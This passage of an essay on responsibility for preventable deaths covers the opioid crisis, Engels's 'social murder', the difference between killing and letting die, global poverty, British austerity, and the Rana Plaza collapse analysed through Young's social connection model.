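Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Li (2025), in *What Drives Risky Prescription Opioid Use?*, separated the effects of person and place by following adults on federal disability insurance who moved between states. People who move keep their genes, upbringing and character, but their doctors, laws and drug supply change. If drug use depended only on the person, it would stay the same after a move.

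In an earlier version of the study, covering 2006 to 2015, when people moved to a state where risky use was 3.5 percentage points more common, their own probability of risky use rose by 1.0 point immediately and by another 0.3 points in each later year. The move closed about 29 per cent of the gap at once, and would close about 70 per cent after five years if the trend continued. The immediate jump suggests that pills were easier to get, and the slow rise suggests that more people were becoming addicted.

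The effect of place also depends on the person. *What drives prescription opioid abuse?* (2018) studied people who moved between counties and found that the effect was four times as large for those who had already used opioids as for those who had not. Like the distracted driver on a badly designed road, a vulnerable person in a place with plenty of pills faces a risk that neither factor would produce alone.

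Finkelstein and colleagues estimated that moderately improving every state's environment (by one standard deviation) would have reduced risky use by two-thirds over the period. MIT's *Study reveals the role of geography in the opioid crisis* reports that laws against "pill mills", clinics that hand out prescriptions with few questions, could have reduced it by 30 per cent between 2006 and 2019 if states had passed them in the 1990s. These estimates come from a model of risky prescription use among disabled people, so the percentages may not apply to deaths or to other people.

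Restricting prescriptions later did much less. Opioid prescriptions fell from 81.3 per 100 people in 2012 to 43.3 in 2020, but deaths from commonly prescribed opioids rose slightly, from 4.5 to 4.9 per 100,000. Staiger takes this as a reason to doubt that prescribing drives use. It could also mean that people already addicted found pills elsewhere. The physician Lynn Webster, in *When Supply Falls, Demand Moves*, adds that prescription supply cannot explain why pain, poverty and trauma so often come before addiction.

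### Deaths of despair

The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton give more weight to why people wanted the drugs. In 2015, they reported that the death rate among white Americans aged 45 to 54 had been rising since the late 1990s, while it kept falling in other rich countries. Much of the rise came from deaths by overdose, suicide and alcoholic liver disease, which they later called "deaths of despair". The rise was largest among people with little education. Case and Deaton blame a decline in working-class life over several decades, as steady jobs, good wages, marriage and churchgoing became less common.

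They calculated that 96,000 fewer people in this group would have died between 1999 and 2013 if the death rate had stayed at its 1998 level. If the rate had kept falling as it had before, about half a million fewer would have died.

The statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out that the average age within the group had risen as the baby boomers grew older. Adjusting for this made the increase smaller, and most of the adjusted increase came before 2005. The economist Christopher Ruhm made a more basic objection. He compared counties and estimated that worsening economic conditions explained less than a tenth of the rise in drug deaths.

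Case and Deaton can reply that despair builds up over a lifetime, so changes in a county's economy over 15 years are a poor measure of it. That is reasonable, but it makes their theory harder to test. Despair cannot easily explain why the triplicate states did so much better, since they had declining industrial towns too. Despair may better explain who died in places where drugs were plentiful. Someone with a good job and a stable family has more to lose by taking drugs, and more help if they want to stop.

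### Purdue and the "abusers"

Members of the Sackler family, which owned Purdue, blamed the users. Richard Sackler, the company's president, called abusers "the culprits and the problem" in a 2001 email quoted in Massachusetts's case against Purdue. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Unsealed Opioid Complaint* (2019) includes an exchange from 2001 in which an acquaintance wrote to him that abusers who died had made a choice and surely knew the risks. Sackler replied that they were not victims but "the victimizers".

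Purdue gave doctors a similar message. The Massachusetts Attorney General quotes a company pamphlet, *Providing Relief, Preventing Abuse*, which stated that addiction "is not caused by drugs" and that exposure triggers it in susceptible people, usually through abuse. The state accused Purdue of telling doctors that trustworthy patients would not become addicted.

Three invented cases show how much this argument leaves out:

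- Ruth hurts her back in 1999 and takes OxyContin exactly as her doctor prescribes, believing that patients like her rarely become addicted. She dies of an overdose four years later.
- Tom crushes a friend's pill at a party in 2003 to get high. He knows that this is dangerous, and it kills him.
- Kay, who has been addicted for years, buys a pill in 2022 that contains the much stronger opioid fentanyl. She dies alone.

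Sackler's argument does not apply to Ruth. Purdue's marketing had taken away the information that made her choice worth having. She was not unusual in starting as a patient, since the Massachusetts Attorney General found 671 people who had filled prescriptions for Purdue's opioids and later died of opioid overdoses. (Purdue's pills did not necessarily cause every one of those deaths.)

Tom knowingly took a risk, and his friends could fairly call it stupid. But Purdue had duties about where its pills went. It later admitted it had no effective programme to keep them off the black market, although it had told the government it did. Tom's recklessness does not excuse Purdue, any more than Daniel's decision to drive past the lay-bys excuses his firm.

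Kay's death is less closely connected to Purdue, especially if she became addicted to a drug Purdue didn't make. In her case, it matters more whether she could have got treatment and whether anyone near her had naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses.

### The settlement and the number of deaths

Purdue pleaded guilty to federal crimes in 2007 and 2020, but no member of the Sackler family has faced criminal charges. In 2024, the Supreme Court rejected a bankruptcy deal that would have protected the family from lawsuits (Associated Press, *The Supreme Court just rejected a deal with the maker of OxyContin*, 2024). Under a new $7.4 billion settlement, family members will pay up to $7 billion over 15 years, and only people and governments that accept the deal give up their right to sue the family.

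In April 2026, a judge sentenced Purdue Pharma for the crimes it had admitted in 2020. Mulvihill (2026), in *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve*, reports that the judge had sent drug dealers to prison for selling OxyContin and regretted that "those who started the epidemic will not serve a sentence". The settlement took effect that spring. Purdue dissolved, and its business passed to Knoa Pharma, which is owned by a non-profit foundation. In October, a judge refused to halt the sale of Richard Sackler's mansion in Connecticut to help pay for the settlement, according to Colliander (2026), in *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas*.

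Most of the money goes to states and local governments. The plan sets aside about $865 million for individuals, who can expect roughly $8,000 or $16,000 each. They have to show that Purdue made the opioids they took, according to The Daily Record's *After waiting years for justice, many Purdue opioid victims are defeated* (2026), and the judge has already rejected more than 40 per cent of claims. A patient like Ruth may have lost her records after 25 years, and Tom never had a prescription. Suing would probably not have helped them, since Knauth, a Reuters journalist, notes that no individual has ever successfully sued Purdue or the Sacklers over a personal addiction.

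Other companies are still settling. In October 2026, the pharmacy chain CVS agreed to pay $315 million to end a federal lawsuit over its opioid prescriptions, according to PBS News' *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case* (2026).

US overdose deaths fell by 40 per cent, from a peak of 112,418 in the year to August 2023 to an estimated 66,937 in the year to April 2026, according to Dasgupta (2026) in *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*. But Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, counted 430 counties where deaths rose in the year to March 2026, compared with 842 where they fell.

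Nobody knows how much of the fall is due to naloxone, treatment, changes in the illegal drug supply or more cautious drug use. The working-class decline that Case and Deaton describe did not reverse in three years, so despair alone is an unlikely explanation. Naloxone can save people whose choices have not changed, much as Sweden's cable barriers save drivers who still drift out of their lanes.

### Changing individuals or changing the system

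Purdue's pamphlet fits a wider pattern that the psychologist Nick Chater and the economist George Loewenstein describe in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2023). They use "i-frame" for policies that try to change how individuals behave under existing rules, and "s-frame" for policies that change the rules. For obesity, calorie labels are an i-frame policy and a tax on sugary drinks is an s-frame policy. They had long supported i-frame policies but came to think that these achieved little and distracted people from larger reforms.

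They also argue that companies promote individual solutions to avoid regulation and taxes. The oil company BP, for example, popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint, and drinks and packaging companies paid for campaigns against litter while opposing laws on returnable bottles.

Some experimental evidence suggests that small measures can displace large ones. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein asked people whether they supported a carbon tax. Support was lower when participants could also choose a "nudge" that enrolled households in green energy by default. Telling them how little the nudge would achieve reduced this effect. However, choosing policies in a survey is different from passing laws, and governments often adopt both small and large measures.

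The journal published many replies alongside the article. Some practitioners said they had never meant nudges to replace taxes and regulation, and had tried to improve existing policies. Hertwig (2023), in *The real cause of our complicity*, thought the criticism did not go far enough, because behavioural scientists had helped companies by presenting people as weak and irrational. Gal and Rucker (2023), in *Behavioral winter*, doubted that the proposed alternative left behavioural science much to contribute. Other commentators pointed out that systems usually change because large numbers of individuals demand it.

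The two frames are also harder to separate than their names suggest. A law that lets pharmacies sell naloxone without a prescription changes the rules, but it saves lives only if individuals buy the drug and carry it. A company's motive for supporting a measure also doesn't show whether the measure works. Advice on storing pills safely may prevent some deaths even if Purdue hoped it would also prevent regulation. The advice does harm if people accept it as a substitute for a better measure.

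### How news stories shift blame

News reports can also affect whom people blame, even when nobody is trying to protect a company. In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar described experiments in which volunteers watched television news he edited. Some saw an "episodic" report about one person, such as a family that could not pay its heating bills. Others saw a "thematic" report about general conditions, such as the national poverty rate. Afterwards, he asked them to say in their own words what caused the problem and who should solve it.

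People who watched thematic reports about poverty were more likely to hold government and society responsible, while those who watched episodic reports more often blamed the poor. The effect varied by subject and was weak for unemployment, which viewers blamed on the economy after either kind of report. Iyengar also found that American networks mostly covered poverty and crime through individual cases.

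The volunteers answered soon after watching, so the experiments do not show how long the effect lasts, but they are a reason to distrust a first reaction to a story about a single overdose. Thematic stories can also mislead by making a particular person's decisions seem irrelevant. What Purdue knew and what Tom did are the same in either kind of report, though people can argue over which story to tell, as many did after the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson.

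### Do structural accounts deny people agency?

Critics say that structural explanations treat poor or addicted people as objects that circumstances push around. The British prison doctor Theodore Dalrymple argues that heroin users are not helpless, and that describing them that way encourages them to believe they cannot stop. Excusing someone completely can also be insulting, because it implies that their decisions do not count.

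Dalrymple is right that many people stop. The American sociologist Lee Robins studied soldiers who served in Vietnam, where about a fifth became addicted to heroin or other opiates. Only about 5 per cent of the addicted soldiers relapsed within ten months of coming home. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that addiction removes all choice. It also supports the structural explanation, because the soldiers had left a place where heroin was cheap and easy to get.

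People still make choices when their options are limited. In Haslanger's example, Lisa freely chooses to give up her job, although unequal pay leaves her with poor options. Structural reforms also depend on people's ability to choose. For example, some clinics give patients shopping vouchers when their drug tests are negative, and these patients stay off drugs longer than others. The vouchers could not work if the patients were unable to respond to reasons.

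Craving and withdrawal can still make stopping very hard, which reduces the blame a person deserves for taking the next dose. The philosopher Hanna Pickard, who has worked in a clinic for people with personality disorders, recommends holding patients responsible without blaming them. Staff can insist that a patient keep her appointments and plan for the next craving, without treating a relapse as proof that she is worthless.

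We can take the same attitude towards the dead. Tom's mother can believe that crushing the pill was her son's own mistake and still expect Purdue to answer for misleading the government about how it controlled its pills.

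## Grading the wrong: killing, letting die and knowing neglect

Purdue misled the government about how it controlled its pills, and people died, but no prosecutor charged it with murder. In 1845 Friedrich Engels, the son of a German cotton manufacturer, accused English society as a whole of murder. He called the crime "social murder" and gave an argument for the phrase.

### Engels's argument

Engels, in *Condition of the Working Class in England*, started from individuals. If one person fatally injures another, we call it manslaughter, and if he knew beforehand that the injury would be fatal, we call it murder. Engels argued that society treats its workers in the same way:

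1. It places them in conditions where they inevitably die too early.
2. It uses the law to keep them there.
3. It knows that thousands of them will die.
4. It lets the conditions continue.

Engels used "society" to mean the class that held political power, so he was accusing the people who could pass laws, not everyone in England. In the extract reprinted as *Friedrich Engels on Social Murder*, he reports that English workers already used the phrase "social murder" for deaths from hunger.

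Much of his evidence came from Manchester. A doctor called P. H. Holland had investigated the suburb of Chorlton-on-Medlock for an official commission, and sorted its streets and houses into three classes. Each year, one person died out of every:

| | Best houses | Middling houses | Worst houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best streets | 51 | 45 | 36 |
| Middling streets | 55 | 38 | 35 |
| Worst streets | no figure | 35 | 25 |

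People in the worst houses on the worst streets were therefore about twice as likely to die in a given year as people in the best houses on the best streets. Engels also cited an official report that more than 57 per cent of working-class children in Manchester died before five, compared with 20 per cent of children of the higher classes.

Housing cannot explain all of this. Holland's rates do not account for age, and illness can cause poverty as well as result from it. Better evidence comes from the bad streets that were improved, where deaths fell by 25 per cent. In a street of 1,000 people with 40 deaths a year, that would mean ten fewer deaths. Holland concluded that hundreds of his neighbours were "annually destroyed for want of the most evident precautions".

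Like most people at the time, Engels wrongly thought that foul air caused fevers. This barely weakens his argument, because the authorities could know that drains saved lives without knowing why.

He also conceded that social murder does not look like murder, partly because "the offence is more one of omission than of commission".

### Which premise does the work?

We can test the premises by dropping them one at a time. If nobody had yet noticed the difference between the streets, the authorities might have been careless, but they could not have been murderers. If they had read Holland's report and started digging drains the next morning, there would be little to accuse them of.

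So the charge requires both knowledge and inaction, but these are not enough. Most people know that children die of malaria and that a donation could save some of them. Someone who buys a new coat instead of donating may be doing wrong, but hardly anyone would call it murder, because the buyer did not put the children in danger and is not keeping them in it.

The second premise is meant to supply what is missing. A factory owner who locks the doors of a burning building has done more than fail to rescue the people inside. No law confined workers to Manchester's slums in this way, and many had moved there from the countryside. But the law did protect property, so a hungry man who took a loaf could expect to be arrested. Engels's argument depends on whether enforcing rules like these counts as harming the people who do badly under them.

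It also depends on an unstated premise, that the ruling class could have done better. Yet Engels wrote that this class lacked the power to do so while "crippled by bourgeois prejudice". If it really had no power, the deaths were not preventable. But prejudice makes people unwilling to act rather than unable, and a council that can afford drains but doesn't want them can still build them.

### What "murder" requires

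Lawyers distinguish several states of mind that can make someone guilty of a death. Suppose a haulage manager sends out a lorry whose brakes fail, and the driver dies.

- **Intention:** he cut the brake pipe because he wanted the driver dead.
- **Knowledge:** he had nothing against the driver, but was practically certain that the brakes would fail and kill him.
- **Recklessness:** he knew there was a serious risk that they would fail, and took it without a good reason.
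- **Negligence:** he never had the brakes checked, although any competent manager would have.

In ordinary speech, the first two are murder and the last is not. English law is similar, although an intention to cause serious injury is enough for murder. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have borrowed from, counts a killing as murder if it is done purposely, knowingly, or with recklessness so extreme that it shows indifference to human life. Other reckless killings are manslaughter, and negligent ones are a lesser crime.

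Engels's definition relies on knowledge, but the authorities knew only that some people would die, not which ones. A transport minister who sets a speed limit of 70 miles an hour knows this too, as do officials who run a vaccination programme with rare fatal reactions, and we do not call them murderers. The charge against Manchester's rulers therefore also depends on their having had no adequate reason for leaving the streets as they were. Holland's remark about evident precautions is important because it bears on this point.

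### Killing and letting die

In 1975 the American philosopher James Rachels argued that letting someone die is not always a lesser wrong than killing them. If it were, Engels's concession about omissions would be serious. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and stands there while he drowns. Jones seems as bad as Smith, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, he applied this to famine and argued that letting people starve is as bad as killing them.

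The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes several replies, of which Warren Quinn's is the most useful for judging institutions. Quinn held that killing is harder to justify than letting die, but that when neither is justified they can be equally bad. He compared this with privacy, where the police need less justification to enter your home than your neighbours do, but an unjustified police raid is no better than an unjustified break-in by a neighbour.

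On this view, a council is sometimes permitted to close a clinic to save money, even when it would not be permitted to poison a well to save the same amount. But if it closes the clinic for no good reason, it cannot defend itself by saying that it only let people die. The bath case therefore does not support Rachels's general conclusion, because neither Smith nor Jones had any justification.

Criminal law treats an omission as a crime only when the person had a duty to act. Under the Model Penal Code, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Actus Reus*, an omission is not an offence unless the law expressly makes it one or imposes a duty to act. Where there is such a duty, an omission can even be murder. Legum's *R. v. Gibbins & Proctor* summarises a 1918 English case in which a man and the woman he lived with starved his seven-year-old daughter to death. The court upheld their murder convictions,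 whereas a stranger who had seen the girl through a window and walked on would have committed no crime.

Engels's charge can therefore hold despite his concession if the people who governed Manchester owed its residents something like a parent's duty of care. They had no such duty in law, but the moral case for one is stronger, because they controlled the drains, the building rules and the taxes, and most workers could not vote.

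### Does ending aid kill people?

Withdrawing help is an action, but it is not always killing. Suppose that, because of a misunderstanding, your accountant is about to give a tenth of your income to a starving village, and you phone to stop him. You have acted, but most people would say that you let the villagers die rather than killed them.

In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, McMahan (1993) tried to explain when removing a protection counts as killing. Kazez (2017) retells two of his cases in *Less Healthcare, Less Regulation*. In one, a Dutch boy plugs a hole in a dyke with his finger, gets hungry and goes home, and the flood drowns people. In the other, a worker seals a pipe that is leaking poisonous gas, then comes back a year later and removes the seal, and the gas kills people. The boy seems to let people die, while the worker seems to kill them.

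For McMahan, the difference is that the boy had to keep his finger in the hole, whereas the seal worked without further effort. It also matters who provided the protection. If a firefighter sets up a net under someone who has jumped from a burning building, and the jumper's enemy pulls it away, the enemy kills the jumper. Withdrawing protection counts as letting die only if you provided it yourself and it either needs your continued support or has not yet begun to work.

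Human Rights Watch (2025) compared the American aid cuts to unplugging life-saving machines. On McMahan's test, this comparison does little to settle whether the cuts killed people or let them die. A doctor who unplugs a respirator to use it for other patients lets the first patient die, while an intruder who unplugs it kills the patient. The United States had provided the HIV drugs itself and would have had to keep buying them, so ending the programme looks like letting die.

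That verdict is complicated by the fact that Congress had voted for the money and the administration withheld it. If the administration was acting for the United States, then the United States withdrew its own aid. If it was defying Congress, it was more like the enemy who removes a net that someone else put in place.

The other is that people had come to rely on the aid. If a lifeguard shouts that he will save a drowning man, the other swimmers turn back, and the lifeguard then changes his mind, the man is worse off than if the lifeguard had never spoken. Similarly, some governments and charities would probably have built up their own HIV services if the United States had not been providing them. For deaths that a year's notice would have prevented, the cuts are closer to killing than refusing to start a programme would have been. McMahan's test misses this because it doesn't take into account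 what others would have done.

Letting people die can be wrong even if it isn't killing. *USAID cuts* (Schaefer, 2025) condemns the cuts without describing them as killing. Schaefer accepts that governments may favour their own citizens, but argues that a dollar does so much more good in a poor country that rich countries still have strong duties to help. One of his examples is Babagana Bukar Mohammed, a seven-year-old Nigerian with sickle cell disease. When he had a fever, his mother took him to a clinic, but a stop-work order had closed it, and he died that night.

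McMahan had doubts about how much his distinction could matter. In a passage quoted in *doing and allowing*, he imagines having to choose between killing one person to save two and letting the two die. He finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than an entire human life.

Wording also affects people's judgements. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between treatments for a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they read that one option would save 200 people for certain, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble. When another group read that 400 people would die under the same option, 22 per cent chose it. People may likewise react differently to "the cuts will kill a million people" and "the programme will no longer save a million people", even when both describe the same facts.

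### Pogge's argument about world poverty

The German philosopher Thomas Pogge argues that rich countries harm the world's poor as well as failing to help them. His argument resembles Engels's on a larger scale. He holds that the governments of rich countries, together with the elites of poor ones, design and impose the rules of the world economy. Imposing these rules harms the poor, he argues, because those responsible can foresee that many people will be desperately poor under them, and a feasible alternative would avoid most of that poverty.

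The rules he has in mind include tariffs and farm subsidies that protect producers in rich countries from competitors in poor ones. He also objects that whoever seizes power in a country can sell its oil and borrow money in its name. This rewards coups and leaves the population to repay the debts.

Many people believe we have strong duties not to harm strangers and weak duties to help them. Pogge accepts this for the sake of argument and tries to show that even someone who believes it must oppose the current rules.

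Risse, in *Do We Owe the Global Poor Assistance or Rectification?*, objects that harm means making someone worse off than some baseline, and that no baseline supports Pogge's conclusion. If the baseline is the past, the poor are better off. In 1820 about three-quarters of the world's people lived on less than a dollar a day in today's terms, compared with about a fifth when Risse was writing, and life expectancy in developing countries had risen from 44 to 64 in fifty years. Another baseline is how the poor would have fared if Europeans had never conquered other continents, but Risse thinks nobody can know that. A comparison with an imaginary fair distribution of resources shows that something is wrong, but not who is to blame.

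In reply, Pogge, in *Baselines for Determining Harm*, measures harm against a just set of rules, which need only fulfil human rights as far as is reasonably possible. He rejects comparison with the past as a baseline. He imagines someone defending American slavery in 1845 on the grounds that slaves were better fed than before and made up a smaller share of the population. Even if that were true, it would not weaken the slaves' claim to be free.

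The slavery example shows that improvement does not excuse an injustice, but not that the world's trade rules are unjust, which Risse disputes. It was obvious what slaveholders were doing and what would happen if they stopped, whereas it is less clear which rules keep people poor. Pogge wrote that nearly 10 million children under five were dying of poverty-related causes each year. Child deaths have since fallen by about half without a fundamental change in the trade rules, so much of the problem could evidently be solved in other ways.

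Patten argues in *Should We Stop Thinking about Poverty in Terms of Helping the Poor?* that Pogge's baseline faces a dilemma. Suppose "just rules" means fair procedures, such as equal tariffs for everyone. If 18 million people die of poverty each year and only two million would die under fair rules, the present rules kill 16 million. Patten finds that number implausible because, even with fair trade, corrupt or indifferent governments would leave many of their citizens poor, and rich democracies often neglect their own poor too.

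Alternatively, "just rules" could mean any rules under which nobody is needlessly destitute. Rich countries then harm the poor whenever they could adopt such rules and do not. Patten imagines two countries, Rich and Poor, which trade on equal terms, with no tariffs on either side. If Rich let Poor impose tariffs but imposed none itself, everyone in Poor would escape poverty. By this standard, Rich harms Poor by insisting on equal terms, even if the wealthy citizens of Poor could end the poverty themselves with a few reforms. Patten concludes that Pogge has relabelled a duty to help as a duty not to harm.

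Pogge replies that domestic causes depend partly on the rules. A dictator is more likely to take and keep power if foreigners will buy the oil. Elsewhere he compares the two kinds of cause to two factories whose chemicals are fairly harmless alone but deadly when they mix in a river. Neither owner can escape responsibility by blaming the other. This reasoning is sound, as the example of the badly designed road and the distracted drivers showed.

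It does not answer the charge of relabelling, which is stronger for some rules than others. If a rich country stops buying oil from a general who has just seized power by force, it stops contributing to harm. If it gives a poor country better terms than it asks for itself, it is helping, and it is fair to call this help. Pogge is most convincing about the first sort of reform. He believes such reforms would prevent most severe poverty, but that is an empirical question his argument leaves open.

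### The revival of "social murder"

Academics rarely used Engels's phrase in the twentieth century. *The reemergence of Engels' concept of social murder* (Medvedyuk, Govender and Raphael, 2021) reviewed journal articles on health and found a revival since 2000, especially in Britain after the Grenfell Tower fire and the spending cuts of the 2010s. Some writers used the phrase for deaths from capitalist exploitation, as Engels had. Others meant deaths from bad public policy, a narrower charge because a government can change a policy without abolishing capitalism.

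*Mainstream News Media's Engagement with Friedrich Engels's Concept of Social Murder* reports a significant rise since 2017 in coverage that evokes social murder, in connection with Grenfell, COVID-19 and austerity in Britain and Canada. A month after the Grenfell fire, John McDonnell, then Labour's shadow chancellor, used the phrase on television to defend his claim that the residents had been murdered by political decisions. The *BMJ*, a leading medical journal, used it in a 2021 editorial about governments' handling of the pandemic.

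Medvedyuk (2024), in *The Specters of Three Victorian-Era Giants are Haunting Public Health*, searched 12 health journals from 2000 to 2023 and found that Engels's influence was growing in public health generally, although writers still referred more often to Rudolf Virchow, a German doctor who wanted political reform. These reviews measure how often people use an idea, so to find out whether "social murder" is accurate, we have to apply Engels's premises to a case.

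### Austerity in Britain

In 2010, a new British government facing a deficit of about 10 per cent of national income began cutting public spending. It reduced benefits, cut grants to local councils, and let the health budget grow much more slowly than before. Life expectancy in England, which had been rising by about a year every four years, almost stopped rising soon after the cuts began.

Estimates of the resulting deaths vary widely, mainly because they use different baselines. David Walsh and colleagues (2022) found about 335,000 more deaths in England, Wales and Scotland between 2012 and 2019 than there would have been if death rates had followed their 1981 to 2011 trend. That figure measures how much improvement slowed, whatever the cause. Death rates also improved more slowly in several other rich countries, including some that made no comparable cuts, though the British slowdown was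 among the worst. Bad flu winters and the fading benefits of earlier progress against heart disease probably contributed too.

Researchers can better estimate the effect of policy by comparing places. Alexandros Alexiou and colleagues (2021) found that life expectancy trends were worse where councils lost more funding, and linked the cuts to about 9,600 extra deaths among people under 75 in England. Yonatan Berman and Tora Hovland (2024) compared areas that lost more from benefit cuts with areas that lost less, and estimated about 190,000 extra deaths between 2010 and 2019. Both studies are limited because the cuts were deepest in poor areas, where health might have worsened anyway.

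Stephen Martin and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid this problem by using differences in funding that did not reflect local health needs. They estimated that slower growth in health and social care spending led to 57,550 extra deaths in England over roughly the four years after 2010. The estimate was highly uncertain, with a range of about 3,000 to 112,000.

Their baseline also assumes that spending could have kept growing as it had in the 2000s, but Labour planned cuts in 2010 too, though slower ones. A realistic alternative government would therefore have prevented fewer deaths than the headline figures. Tens of thousands over the decade is plausible, but the evidence cannot rule out a much smaller number.

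Engels's first and fourth premises partly hold, since poor people did die earlier and the cuts continued for years. People on disability benefits also had little chance of escaping the cuts. Ministers' knowledge is harder to establish. In 2010 they had no estimate that their budget would kill people, and could reasonably have hoped that growth would soon return. Researchers gave clearer warnings later. In early 2017, one group suggested that cuts to health and social care were to blame for a jump in deaths in 2015. The Department of Health called their report "a triumph of personal bias over research". The evidence was disputed, so ministers did not know in Engels's sense. But a government that learns its policy may be killing people ought to investigate rather than dismiss the researchers.

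The evidence that the government knew of the harm is strongest for one narrower policy, the test of whether disabled people were fit for work. In January 2014 a London coroner wrote to the Department for Work and Pensions about Michael O'Sullivan, who had killed himself. She had concluded that the trigger was being found fit for work, and that the assessors had not obtained his doctors' views. Benjamin Barr and colleagues (2015) later linked the reassessment programme to about 590 extra suicides in England. The department could have asked for the medical evidence at modest cost, so any failure to fix the process after the coroner's letter looks reckless.

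"Social murder" therefore overstates what we know about austerity as a whole. Some of the deaths probably came from choices that reasonable people could defend at the time, and others from failing to look for harm or respond to specific warnings. The state had stronger duties to its own citizens than to foreigners, because it was withdrawing support from them that many had paid for through their taxes.

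### A scale of wrongs

Preventable deaths can be graded roughly as follows, from the least serious to the most:

| Grade | What puts a death here | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable misfortune | No feasible alternative would have prevented it | Tuberculosis in the eighteenth century |
| Blameless failure | Somebody could have prevented it, but had no reason to know | A crash caused by an undetectable software fault |
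| Negligence | Those in charge should have known | A planner who leaves drivers' complaints unopened |
| Recklessness | They knew of a serious risk and had no good reason to take it | A manager who sends out a lorry with doubtful brakes |
| Knowing neglect | They were practically certain that people would die, had a duty to prevent it and could have done so at a reasonable cost | A council that reads Holland's report and leaves the drains alone |
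| Knowing killing | They also put people in danger or stopped them from escaping | An owner who locks the doors of a burning factory |
| Intended killing | The deaths were the aim, or a means to it | An army that starves civilians to force a surrender |

The top row does not really describe a preventable death, but people often confuse the two. The order of the lower rows is only a default. For example, the couple who starved the little girl let her die, but their crime belongs with the worst killings if they wanted her dead.

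A single fact can move a case several rows. A coroner's letter can turn negligence into recklessness, and a reliable forecast can turn recklessness into knowing neglect. A case is worse if the remedy was inexpensive, but may be excused altogether if the remedy would have led to other deaths. It is closer to killing if someone blocked other people's help, and further from it if they gave others time to take over. The number of deaths does not change the grade, because a careless mistake that kills a hundred people is still careless. However, people should take more care when more lives are at stake, so someone whose decisions affect millions has more reason to check what those decisions do.

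## Choosing a response: blame, compensation or reform

Judging how serious a wrong is helps to decide who deserves punishment and how much. But punishing the guilty may leave the victims' families without compensation and the danger in place. After a factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, courts, a compensation fund and a safety agreement each addressed part of the problem, with very different results.

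### The collapse of Rana Plaza

Rana Plaza was an eight-storey building in Savar, near Dhaka, with shops and a bank on the lower floors and five clothing factories above. On 23 April 2013, cracks appeared in its walls and pillars. An engineer said it was unsafe and everyone left. The bank told its staff to stay away the next day, but factory managers ordered their workers back in. That morning the power failed, generators on the upper floors started, and the building collapsed within minutes. BSS's *Court to hear arguments afresh in Rana Plaza corruption case* (2026) reports that the case documents record 1,136 dead and more than 1,500 injured.

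The bank provides an unusually clear baseline. If the factory managers had done the same, nearly all the workers would have lived.

| Party | What it did | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Sohel Rana, who ran the building | Housed factories in a building designed for shops and offices, and said it was safe after the cracks appeared | Liable |
| Factory owners and managers | Sent workers back in, in some cases by threatening to withhold a month's pay | Liable |
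| Local officials | Approved the building without proper authority, and played down the cracks | Liable, to differing degrees |
| National government | Employed only 18 labour inspectors for the whole Dhaka district | Partly liable, partly connected |
| Clothing brands | Placed orders, and relied on audits that did not check whether the building was sound | Mostly connected |
| Shoppers | Bought the clothes | Connected |

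Some of the brands deserve more blame than the word "connected" implies. A clothing factory in the same area had collapsed in 2005, killing 64 people, and a fire at the Tazreen Fashions factory killed at least 112 in November 2012. Unions had proposed a binding safety agreement in 2011. Walmart's representative told a meeting in Dhaka that it was not financially feasible for brands to pay for the repairs, and by the end of 2012 only two companies had signed. The brands did not know about the cracks in Rana Plaza, but they knew that Bangladeshi factories were dangerous and had turned down an agreement to make them safer.

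### Young's two models

Iris Marion Young calls the usual way of assigning responsibility the liability model. It picks out the people whose voluntary actions caused a harm and, by implication, clears everyone else. She thinks this model is right for managers who break the law, but it leaves out most of the people who keep a harmful trade going. She therefore adds a social connection model, in which everyone who takes part in a structure that produces injustice shares a duty to change it.

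On the liability model, a wrong is a departure from normal conditions, which we assume are acceptable. Young questions those conditions. She describes how the American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes from the Philippines through an importer, which used a local exporter. The exporter used a contractor, which divided the work among smaller factories and people sewing at home. Wages often came to less than 6 per cent of the shop price. Asking for a lower price is normal at every stage, even if it leaves the factory with no money for a fire escape.

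In Young's account, forward-looking responsibility is shared, and people can carry it out only by acting together. One shopper can do little, but thousands of shoppers, along with unions and city governments that buy uniforms, might make a factory safer.

Young thinks the workers share the duty too, though she doesn't mean that they are to blame. They have the most to gain from reform and know things that outsiders do not, such as which exits are locked. She cites research finding that employers' monitoring schemes often fail when they leave workers out.

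She also has a practical reason for not blaming people at the far end of the chain: people who feel accused look for excuses or somebody else to accuse. After the collapse, Benetton first denied that any of the factories supplied it, then changed its account when photographs showed its labels in the rubble.

### How much each participant must do

If everyone shares the duty, we need some way to tell what a multinational company owes from what a teenager buying a T-shirt owes. Young offered four guides in *Responsibility for Justice*, a book published in 2011, five years after her death. Guljar (2026), in *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*, sets them out as follows:

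- Power is the ability to influence the process. A brand that buys half of a factory's output can insist on an inspection, whereas a shopper can't.
- Privilege is how much someone benefits. Shareholders and shoppers both gain from cheap clothes, even if they never asked for unsafe factories.
- Interest is how much someone stands to gain from change, and here the workers come first.
- Collective ability is access to a group that can already act, such as a union, a trade association or a student campaign.

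The philosophers Christian Barry and Luara Ferracioli object that these guides leave too much undecided. A garment worker has a great deal of interest and little power, while a shareholder has a great deal of power and little interest, but the guides provide no way to weigh interest against power. A shopper also cannot use them to decide whether writing to a retailer is enough, or whether she should work on factory safety rather than housing or climate change.

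Guljar replies that Young meant the guides to inform judgement, not to serve as a formula. That is a fair answer for individuals, since many ordinary duties leave room for choice. A parent has to make sure a child learns to swim, for example, but can decide how and when. The answer is less satisfactory for companies. If 200 brands buy from the same country, each can say that its share is small and that it will act when the others do, so they need an agreement that sets how much each one pays.

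### Whether taking part creates the duty

In *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, Gunnemyr accepts that people can have duties to change unjust structures but denies that taking part in those structures creates the duties.

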